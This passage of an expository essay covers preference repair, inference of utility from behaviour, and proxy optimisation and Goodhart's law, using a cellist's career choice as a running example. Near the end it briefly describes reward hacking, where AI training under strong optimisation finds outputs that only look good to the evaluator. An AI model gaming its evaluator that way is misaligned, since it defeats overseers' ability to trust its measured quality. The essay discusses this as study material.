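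(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

When the agent has compared every pair, there is a shortcut. To score each option, we add the strengths of the preferences for it, subtract the strengths of those against it, and divide by the number of options. If A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1, then A scores (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B scores (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

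| Comparison | Stated strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The Hodge decomposition splits the preferences into a ranking and a remainder that runs around in cycles. Here the remainder is $200 on every arrow. The professor would need $200 to take C instead of B, so the remainder contains that whole preference, and B and C tie in the ranking, below A. If he had asked for only $190, C would rank above B, because in this cycle B ranks above C only if his preference for B over C is stronger than the average of the other two preferences. Reversing his weakest preference would instead give the ranking A, B, C and keep both of the stronger ones.

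The remainder also shows how much to trust the ranking. The squared strengths the professor stated sum to 14 and the squared remainders to 12, so about 86% of what he reported is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call this measure a "certificate of reliability" and hold that no reasonable overall ranking exists when the remainder is large, so by their standard he shouldn't rely on his scores.

With more options, the remainder can be divided further into cycles among three options and longer loops that do not break down into such triangles. The longer loops can occur only if some pairs have not been compared. If most of the remainder is in triangles, the ranking may be reliable overall but unreliable among options ranked close together. For example, people might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the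 second group to the first.

If the graph doesn't give strengths, the method treats every arrow as equally strong. The professor's three jobs then all score zero, so he should be indifferent between them. Minimal editing would have him give up one preference, with no reason to choose one over another, while the Hodge method has him give up all three. Which is better depends on whether he minds an arbitrary choice more than the loss of his preferences. A practical advantage of the Hodge method is that it is quick to compute, because it is an ordinary least-squares problem.

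The method can also rank options that the agent couldn't compare. Suppose the cellist can't compare working in a hospital with playing in an orchestra, but she would teach music in a school instead of working in the hospital for an extra $4,000 a year, and instead of playing in the orchestra for an extra $6,000. The method then puts the orchestra $2,000 above the hospital. This ranking depends on the accuracy of both figures. If she still can't compare the hospital and the orchestra after a small rise in one salary, at least one of her figures is probably a range, and the orchestra may rank above or below the hospital.

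### Preferences as a vector field

When options vary continuously, there are too many to draw as separate points. niplav describes an approach by Aird and Shovelain that places an arrow at every point of a space, such as all combinations of wealth and security. Each arrow points in the direction the agent would like to move. If the preferences are consistent, the arrows all point uphill on some landscape, whose height at each point is the agent's utility.

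When preferences are inconsistent, the arrows representing them can form loops, so that someone who follows them moves to something they prefer at every step yet returns to where they started. Curl measures this rotation. Helmholtz decomposition separates the rotating part of the field from the part that is the gradient of a utility function, much as the Hodge decomposition separates a consistent ranking from the remainder.

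Removing the curl doesn't always remove every cycle. If the space has a hole because some combinations are impossible, the arrows can lead in a circle around the hole even though the curl is zero everywhere. These cycles are the continuous counterpart of the long loops that contain no triangles.

### Why lotteries are harder

The professor cannot tell from an ordering of A, B and C whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. Making decisions under uncertainty requires that information, so niplav also looks for a way to represent and repair preferences over lotteries, but finds neither of two candidates satisfactory.

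We could represent an agent's stated preferences as a graph with a strength on each arrow. If the strengths are consistent, they determine a score for every option, which can serve as its utility. But the graph cannot record how people's preferences over lotteries actually go wrong. Suppose someone is choosing between lotteries that give either A or B. They prefer a 60% chance of A to a 50% chance, but prefer a 10% chance of A to a 20% chance. The first preference requires an arrow from A to B, and the second an arrow from B to A. If we draw both, the graph records a conflict but not which lotteries the person preferred. It loses the Allais pattern for a similar reason.

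When the strengths are sums of money, the professor's scores predict his choices between gambles only if he is neutral about financial risk, and many people are not.

The other candidate is to record the agent's preference between every pair of lotteries. But there are infinitely many lotteries, and an arbitrary set of preferences over them may have no finite description. In niplav's extreme example, an agent's preferences depend on whether a computer program could calculate a lottery's probability. The essay offers no method for repairing preferences in this form. So the procedure that works best produces an ordering rather than the utility function that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would have supplied.

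Even without lotteries, a graph can't represent some preferences, because an arrow between a and b can't depend on what other options are available. For example, an agent may prefer a to b when they are the only options, but b to a when c is also available.

### When the set of options changes

The proposed use is to carry preferences over to a new model of the world, a problem de Blanc addressed by matching the states of two models. In niplav's version, the agent already knows how the old concepts correspond to the new ones. Each old option divides into new options in stated proportions, and each old preference divides in the same way. If the agent preferred X to Y with strength w, and a fraction c of X turns out to be P and a fraction d of Y turns out to be Q, then the preference for P over Q gains a strength of c × d × w. The resulting preferences may contain cycles, which the Hodge method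 then removes.

The essay's example is an agent that prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, and then learns to classify them as mammals, insects, birds and fish. Half of the land animals are mammals and half are insects, while the water animals are mostly fish with a few mammals. Suppose the preference for land over water animals has strength 2, and water animals are 90% fish and 10% mammals. The preference for mammals over fish then gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, and so does the preference for insects over fish.

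But the preference for insects over mammals also gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, only because some mammals live in the sea. The agent never had a view about insects and mammals, and might well regard this preference as an artefact of the calculation.

The method is faster than de Blanc's and doesn't require a model of how the world behaves, but it cannot find the correspondence between old and new concepts, which is often the hard part. Two agents that begin with the same preferences and learn the same things can still end up with different preferences if one removes its inconsistencies after each change of concepts and the other waits until the last change.

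### Why the fewest changes?

Looking for the closest ordering makes sense if the agent has a true ordering and sometimes misreports it. If each comparison has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half and independent of the other comparisons, the ordering that contradicts the fewest comparisons is the most likely to be the true one. According to niplav, Kirchner (2022) trained a neural network that reconstructed orderings even when 10% of the comparisons were noise.

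Cycles need not be errors, though. Jiang and colleagues point out that a person who judges options by several criteria can end up with a cycle. Suppose the professor prefers the better title when salaries differ by $500 or less, and the better salary when they differ by more. These rules produce his cycle even when he applies them correctly, so there is no true ordering for the method to recover.

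A general statement of preference can rank many pairs of outcomes, so it is also unclear what should count as one change. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) study how to reconcile such statements from several people, such as travellers who want an airport near the city centre and residents who want it far away. They show that the goals of discarding the fewest statements and altering the fewest rankings can conflict, although in their experiments discarding the fewest statements struck a good balance between the two.

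Dropping either of the professor's rules breaks the cycle, so counting rules gives a tie. If we instead count the rankings each rule supports, dropping the salary rule is the smaller change, because that rule supports only one. Dropping it leaves the ordering A, B, C. Counting arrows alone gives the original three-way tie, and two of the three tied repairs match neither rule. For example, if he gives up his preference for A over B but keeps B over C, he follows the title rule in one case and ignores it in the other. Rauer and colleagues warn that cutting arrows can leave preferences that no subset of the original statements would produce.

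A reader of niplav's earlier draft replied that the agent's meta-preferences, its preferences about its own preferences, should guide the repair. The reader suggested penalties for particular edits, such as counting the removal of an arrow as 1.5 times as bad as an addition. That particular penalty has no effect when the result must be a strict ordering. Every removal forces one extra addition, so the best repair is the one with the fewest removals, however the two kinds of edit are weighted. The answer to the draft's question of whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one therefore doesn't affect the result either.

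Setting a separate penalty for removing each arrow can narrow the result to one ordering. Suppose the professor is most attached to his preference for A over B and least attached to his preference for C over A. If the penalty is highest for removing the first preference and lowest for removing the second, only the ordering A, B, C would remain. He would then have some reason to endorse it, since the repair would reflect his own view of which preferences matter most.

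But suppose he decides that caring about titles is vanity and that he ought to go by salary alone. That gives C, B, A, which reverses two of his three preferences. No set of positive penalties can select this ordering, because B, C, A reverses only one of those two and so always has a lower total penalty. He would have to replace the preferences he disowns before the penalties were added up. He would then already have a consistent ordering and would not need to search for the closest one.

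The cellist, by contrast, disowns none of her preferences, but her graph has no comparison between medicine and the cello. Adding an arrow in either direction is a single change, so unless her other comparisons favour one direction, only her meta-preferences can break the tie. Wanting to be someone who puts patients first might be enough, but she may be as torn about that as she is about the careers.

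## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

The cellist's stated comparisons don't rank her two careers, but her behaviour might be enough to infer a ranking. Suppose she practises for three hours every evening and has let four orchestra auditions pass without applying. An observer who watched her for long enough could look for the utility function that best explains what she does, without asking her anything.

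Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Researchers in both assume that a person gets a reward for each action in each situation and tries to maximise the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function assigns a number to each of these rewards, and the total serves as utility. The observer searches for a reward function under which the observed choices are the best available, or nearly so. In the largest real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the quality of the recommended routes rose by 16–24%.

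Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits many reward functions. If every action earns zero, no action is better than any other, so the zero function fits anything the agent does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less trivial family. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

Φ(s) − γ × (the expected value of Φ in the next state)

to each reward, where γ is the weight of next year's rewards relative to this year's. For example, let Φ be −50 for a one-year medical course and 0 everywhere else. Enrolling now earns a bonus of 50γ, but the year on the course costs 50, which is worth 50γ at the time of enrolling. The two cancel, so every choice stays the same.

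An observer can exclude the zero function by assuming that the agent wants something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching the agent choose optimally in enough different environments can resolve the other ambiguity. Their paper is about a worse ambiguity, which arises when the agent makes mistakes and which further observation cannot remove.

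### Goals and mistakes

The missed auditions could mean that the cellist doesn't want an orchestra seat, or that she badly wants one and is too frightened to try. The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose noisily. In the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, if she spends each free Saturday either volunteering at a hospital (utility h) or rehearsing (utility r), the chance that she volunteers is

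1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − r))),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she volunteers on 73% of her Saturdays. That makes β(h − r) about 1. If β is 1, volunteering is better by one point, and if β is 0.1, it is better by ten. If β is −1, rehearsing is better by one point, and she tends to choose what she likes less. Her Saturdays fix only the product. An observer who takes β to be positive has already assumed that she mostly succeeds in doing what she wants.

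The formula can't represent a gap in her preferences either. If she split her Saturdays evenly, the observer would conclude that she was indifferent, even if the small-improvement test showed that she was not.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's general statement of the problem, a policy π gives the agent's action in every state. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour when p(R) = π. Perfect observation reveals only π, so the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it. Any reward function can be part of a compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

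Three very different pairs fit every agent:

- A rational agent gets 1 for whatever action π picks in each state and 0 for any other action, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- A perfectly irrational agent has the opposite reward function, with −1 in place of 1, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- An agent with no goal gets 0 for everything and follows π out of habit.

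This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose that, under some reward function, the cellist's best possible life scores 100 and her worst scores 0. If an assistant steers her to a life worth 50, she ends up 50 points short of the best possible life, and she is just as far short if the opposite function is correct. Steering her closer to either end of the scale increases her loss under one of the two functions. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which her loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

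### Three buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the ambiguity with an agent called H. On each turn, H presses button B(0). If an outsider presses button X, H switches to pressing B(1), and another press of X makes it switch back. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire algorithm.

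Suppose that H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. Armstrong considers three reward functions:

| Reward function | H gets a point for | H's score | What pressing X does |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | each press of B(0) | 6 out of 10 | Overrides H's wishes, like coercive brain surgery |
| R(1) | each press of B(1) | 4 out of 10 | Frees H to do what it wants, as if from tiresome social obligations |
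| R(2) | B(0) after an even number of presses of X, B(1) after an odd number | 10 out of 10 | Changes what H enjoys |

All three fit the algorithm, and further observation of H could not favour one of them.

One reader of the essay replied that H has no values, just as a retractable pen has none even though pressing a button changes what it does. Armstrong answered that many human values are like H, swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to what the person values. Another reader suggested chess programs as clearer cases of agents with goals. But a program that avoids giving up its bishops may value bishops, or it may aim to win and overrate them because of bad programming.

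The same reader then proposed assuming only that the agent learns. A small child who reliably takes a cupcake over a cricket by the fiftieth offer probably prefers the cupcake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a precise version of this assumption, in which the agent's average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out the agent's favourite action in each state, but in general nothing else about its preferences. This is not enough to determine a utility function, which must also compare the alternatives the agent rejects. The assumption is also sometimes false, as when a smoker who has gone from one cigarette a day to twenty wishes to quit.

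### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd hypothesis that an agent perfectly fails at everything it attempts. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Take the simplest pair compatible with the agent's behaviour. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives π. Another short program can turn π into any of the three pairs that fit every agent. To build the rational agent's reward function, for example, it only has to check whether an action is the one that π picks. So for each of the three,

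K(the pair) ≤ K(the simplest compatible pair) + c,

where c covers the extra programs and does not grow with the complexity of the agent. If the simplest pair took a million bits to describe and c were a thousand, none of the three would take more than 1,001,000.

A second argument starts from whichever pair (p, R) of planner and reward function we would regard as correct. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p treats its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The pair with the opposite goal therefore fits the behaviour equally well, and describing it takes at most a couple of extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the cellist wants to play in an orchestra or to avoid it.

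The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. This strengthens the result, since an observer who knew less would be no better off. The proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which these conversions are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the correct pair as a single 0, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time as well as length, which doesn't help, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That requirement would exclude the three pairs, but it should still admit mixtures, such as an agent that follows habit in half of all states and maximises reward in the rest.

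They only conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the three. Their evidence is that a pair that matches human judgement has to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, so the planner would have to include the size of both effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, including whether Allais's pattern of choices is one. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pairs, and even if it is false, that preference does not rule out the pair with the opposite goal.

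### How people infer one another's aims

People constantly infer one another's aims, and they often agree about what those aims are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built assumptions of this kind into a program. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay. If k is 1 and we count in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so $100 today is better. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44, so the larger sum is better. Someone who discounts this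 way plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the thirtieth day arrives.

In the program's simple world, an agent walks across a grid to find somewhere to eat. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its own changes of mind, sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Given a route, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random noise.

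Evans and colleagues gave their model, which allows for discounting, three trips by the same agent, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the cafe. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the cafe only as noise.

They also tested whether people reason this way. One group of 120 subjects, who knew the agent was well informed, gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 subjects, who did not know this, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program's three leading explanations matched theirs. Of 50 subjects who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may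 have been evenly divided.

The agent is imaginary, so there was no true preference to recover. The experiments test whether the program agrees with people, and Evans and colleagues want an alternative to that standard. The program also treats the undiscounted utilities as what the agent really wants. Someone who thinks an immediate pleasure deserves its extra weight could say the agent's mistake was setting off for the cafe. Somebody has to decide which choice was the mistake before the method can work, and who should decide that is a separate question.

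### Research since 2025

Researchers now mostly accept the limit and look for a better source for the missing assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people turn goals into actions from tasks where the goal is known. In an earlier study that it cites, researchers estimated people's driving skill by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. The method depends on people making similar mistakes when their goals are unknown, and a driving test would reveal little about a fear of auditions. For AI systems that learn from people's ratings, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement, so that those ratings count for less, but someone still has to decide what counts as a distortion.

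Experiments can reveal some of what passive observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Suppose the user recognises 90% of successes but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. Options that succeed 60% and 20% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 50% of the time. The user acts exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed at those rates, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two apart.

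Confirmation bias, where users discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect. If an experimenter makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it and a biased one tends to stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts confident enough, the experimenter can tell the two apart as reliably as they like with a finite run of failures. But the proof assumes that the bias takes a particular form. It also assumes that every user wants successes, so it doesn't cover an unbiased user who stays because they like the option for its own sake.

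More realistic accounts of decision-making add further unknowns. Behaviour only partly identifies an agent's beliefs about how the world works, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows for agents for whom attention is costly, and the observer then gets a set of possible utility functions and attention costs.

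*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises an objection closer to the cellist's problem. If some values have no common measure, there is no true utility function for an observer to estimate, however well the observer understands her mistakes.

### Armstrong's synthesis agenda

Armstrong's own response is to look inside the agent. He and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't hold the tens, having worked out the odds. Or she may hope to seduce him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he does hold them. Calling fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If we could see that she had calculated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would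 need to know which of her mental processes represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for constructing a single utility function from preferences found in a person's mental models. Its raw material is partial preferences, which compare situations in one respect and hold the rest fixed. *simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". The proposed procedure has four main steps:

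1. Elicit partial preferences with brief hypothetical questions, which should avoid leading the person into new preferences, and give each a weight according to its intensity.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to a ranking of all possible worlds in that one respect. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft.
3. Adjust the weights to reflect meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it, and a weak one need not override a strong ordinary preference.
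4. Put the rankings on a common scale, multiply them by their weights and add them up.

A person's preferences about the procedure itself, such as a wish for simplicity, can then change how the procedure combines their other preferences. The resulting function describes one person at roughly one time. It excludes wishes that rest on factual errors, but a bigot's function would still include bigoted preferences.

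Suppose the cellist's concern for patients favours medicine with a weight of 4, her wish to please her parents favours it with a weight of 3, and her love of music favours the cello with a weight of 6. Medicine wins by 7 to 6. She would rather not let her parents decide, so step 3 reduces the weight of her wish to please them. If it falls to 1, the cello wins by 6 to 5. If it falls only to 2.5, medicine still wins by 6.5 to 6. The procedure can take into account that she disowns one of her preferences, unlike a repair that makes the fewest changes to her stated preferences, but someone has to decide how far to reduce that preference's weight.

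The designer has to make many such decisions. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as leaving most of the inference to an AI, while people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. Armstrong acknowledges that counting what happens in mental models as preferences is already a normative assumption. The designer also has to choose the common scale, how far to discount opinions about extreme situations, and the default rules that apply until the person's meta-preferences change them. Armstrong describes the utility function as something we construct rather than discover.

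Much of the procedure is still a sketch. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and the example suggested a possibly cleaner way to combine these preferences. One critic objected that extending a preference for pleasant experiences to all possible worlds requires a consciousness detector, which Demski noted nobody can yet write. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and assigned the problem to the part of the agenda that links mental symbols to the world. He also expects people to resist being told what they really want, and suggests involving them in building the function.

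Armstrong hopes that the designer's choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version would avoid disasters. A strong preference against killing everyone, for example, should outweigh any errors elsewhere. But neither of the cellist's careers would be a disaster, so two versions that both avoid disasters could still rank her careers differently.

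## Writing down a simpler utility function and maximising it

Armstrong's procedure tries to put everything a person cares about into one function. The cellist could write a simpler function this evening if she left out some of what she cares about. She can estimate how many patients she would help in each career but has no idea how to measure music, so she could count only patients, in which case medicine easily scores higher.

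Her function is a proxy, a simpler utility function that someone maximises in place of what they value. Neth gives familiar examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or GDP when we care about welfare. A proxy is definite and easy to use, so it passes two of the three tests for a formalisation. But it leaves out things the agent cares about, and whether she should accept it depends on how much harm those omissions do when she acts on it.

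### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and attempts to state it mathematically are recent.

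*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Its example of choosing basketball players by height alone illustrates the simplest, and we can stretch it to cover the rest:

- Regressional: height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.
- Extremal: a coach who searches hard enough for height may find someone so tall that he can barely run. The usual correlation doesn't hold that far out.
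- Causal: thick-soled shoes make players taller but no better, because raising the measure doesn't raise the thing it measured.
- Adversarial: candidates who know the rule wear the shoes to the trial.

The harm from Goodhart's law depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare, pushing the measure up does little harm. If huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge values of the goal, the options with the highest scores mostly owe those scores to error. Among those options, a higher score goes with a worse result.

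### A model with two features

The cellist's problem is different from random error, because her proxy leaves out music altogether. Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) and asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Neth's paper revises a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) that was built to study AI systems with incomplete goals.

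In the model, the state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that matters, and no feature can fall below its lower bound. True utility, u, depends on all n features, but the proxy, û, depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if its cost c(s) is at most zero. All three functions are continuous and increase with every feature they cover, so more of anything is better but also costs more. An optimiser, human or artificial, changes the state until û is as high as possible. The basic model contains no uncertainty.

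In Neth's example, the features are happiness (x) and beauty (y), true utility is x + y, and neither feature can fall below 0. The feasible states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state divides this budget equally. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy sets y to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20, so 2ˣ is 19 and x is about 4.25. True utility is then also about 4.25.

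Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6. On one possible route to the proxy's maximum, the optimiser gives up no beauty until the budget runs out:

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Budget used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true utility rises and then falls. Gaining the last 0.08 of happiness requires giving up a whole unit of beauty. If the world had started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, maximising the same proxy would have raised true utility slightly.

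Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's larger example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. If the designers maximise only the first two features, the site may pass through the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, but it ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a utility of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, the site ends up worse than it started whichever two features the designers choose.

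The pattern also appears outside toy models. Neth points to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports similar curves for AI systems trained on a simplified measure of quality.

### What happens to the omitted features

In both examples, the features missing from the proxy end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

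To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some omitted feature is still above its bound. The optimiser could lower that feature a little, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum.

The proof assumes that the proxy increases with its own features, but it doesn't assume that true utility increases with them. It therefore also applies when the proxy tracks something we don't value but that usually accompanies something we do. If true utility is x and the proxy is y, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however well the two were correlated before. Neth offers this as an explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

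All this concerns the long run. The model doesn't specify the optimiser's route or speed, so we can't use the theorem to work out when the harm begins, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same course in the training of AI models, where a high score goes with real quality early on and strong optimisation later finds outputs that only look good to the evaluator. The cellist has a limited number of choices to make, and choosing the better-scoring of two careers is very weak optimisation. Searching thousands of possible lives for the one with the most patients would be much stronger.

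The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Suppose we change Neth's example so that happiness takes eight times as many resources and beauty counts double. The best state then contains no happiness, so maximising a proxy that omits happiness produces that state. To conclude that maximising a proxy is harmful, we also need to know that it is bad for every omitted feature to be at its minimum.

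### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fill this gap with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It ignores the lower bounds and requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost limit is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either breaks the cost limit or lowers true utility below that level.

The condition fails if, for example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so a proxy that counts only y does no harm. But the happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, because each further unit of happiness requires giving up twice as much as the last.

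Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising every such proxy will eventually push true utility to any given level or below, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. For instance, if beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would bring true utility to about −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, it would bring true utility to about −95.7.

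The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem depends heavily on the proviso. In the original example, beauty can't fall below 0, and somebody who starts at (2, 2) gains by maximising happiness even though Compactness holds. The theorem describes what would happen if things could get bad enough, which perhaps they can't.

The other is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a floor. If true utility can never fall below some level, all affordable states reach that level, and they extend downwards without limit. Yet a floor needn't prevent proxy failure. Neth replaces x + y with

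1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state exactly as before. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) still ends in a worse state, but Compactness no longer holds. Surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Unbounded utility functions also cause trouble under uncertainty, as unbounded sums of money did in Nicolas Bernoulli's game.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

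Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds when every feasible state that maximises true utility has some omitted feature above its minimum. Together with the theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

To make the condition plausible, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources, some of whom are absent. It would be odd if the best agreement gave the absent people nothing. But this establishes little, because failing to reach the best possible state is only a weak objection to maximising the proxy. Starting from (2, 2), maximising the proxy fails to reach that state but still gives a better result than doing nothing.

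Actual Balance instead compares the outcome with the starting point. It holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Maximising the proxy does leave things worse when it starts from (3, 3), but not from (2, 2).

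Given the theorem, Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports, because it already ranks the present state above every state where the optimiser could end up. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. For example, a department that publishes significant papers would probably do worse if it published only trivial ones, however many. This argument is less convincing for people whose present situation is miserable, who may have little to lose. The condition is perhaps most useful as something to check before adopting a proxy.

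The cellist could answer that question even though her preferences are vague. Actual Balance depends only on how the agent ranks states, and Neth notes that the ranking need not be complete. It can therefore apply to her, although the model assumes that true utility exists and she has no rate for trading patients against music. Let x now be the good she does for patients and y the music in her life, with the same budget. Suppose she thinks that a unit of y is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of x. Her set of utility functions then consists of x + wy for every w from 1/2 to 2.

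At (3, 3) these functions give scores from 4.5 to 9, while the proxy's maximum scores about 4.25 on all of them. She therefore prefers her present life to the one that counting patients would lead to, without having to settle on a value of w. If her present life were at (2, 2), it would score from 3 to 6, depending on w, so she wouldn't rank it against the proxy's maximum.

Where numbers are available, Neth uses them to measure the loss from maximising a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best state minus that of the proxy's maximum, which is about 2.4 in the original example. Working out and maximising true utility is worthwhile if the effort reduces utility by less than that. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting point minus that of the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), so maximising the proxy is an improvement on (2, 2).

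### Proxies that omit nothing

The cellist might try to avoid the problem by including music and guessing its weight. Neth's results don't cover this case, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising a proxy that includes every feature can still end badly if the proxy trades them off at the wrong rates.

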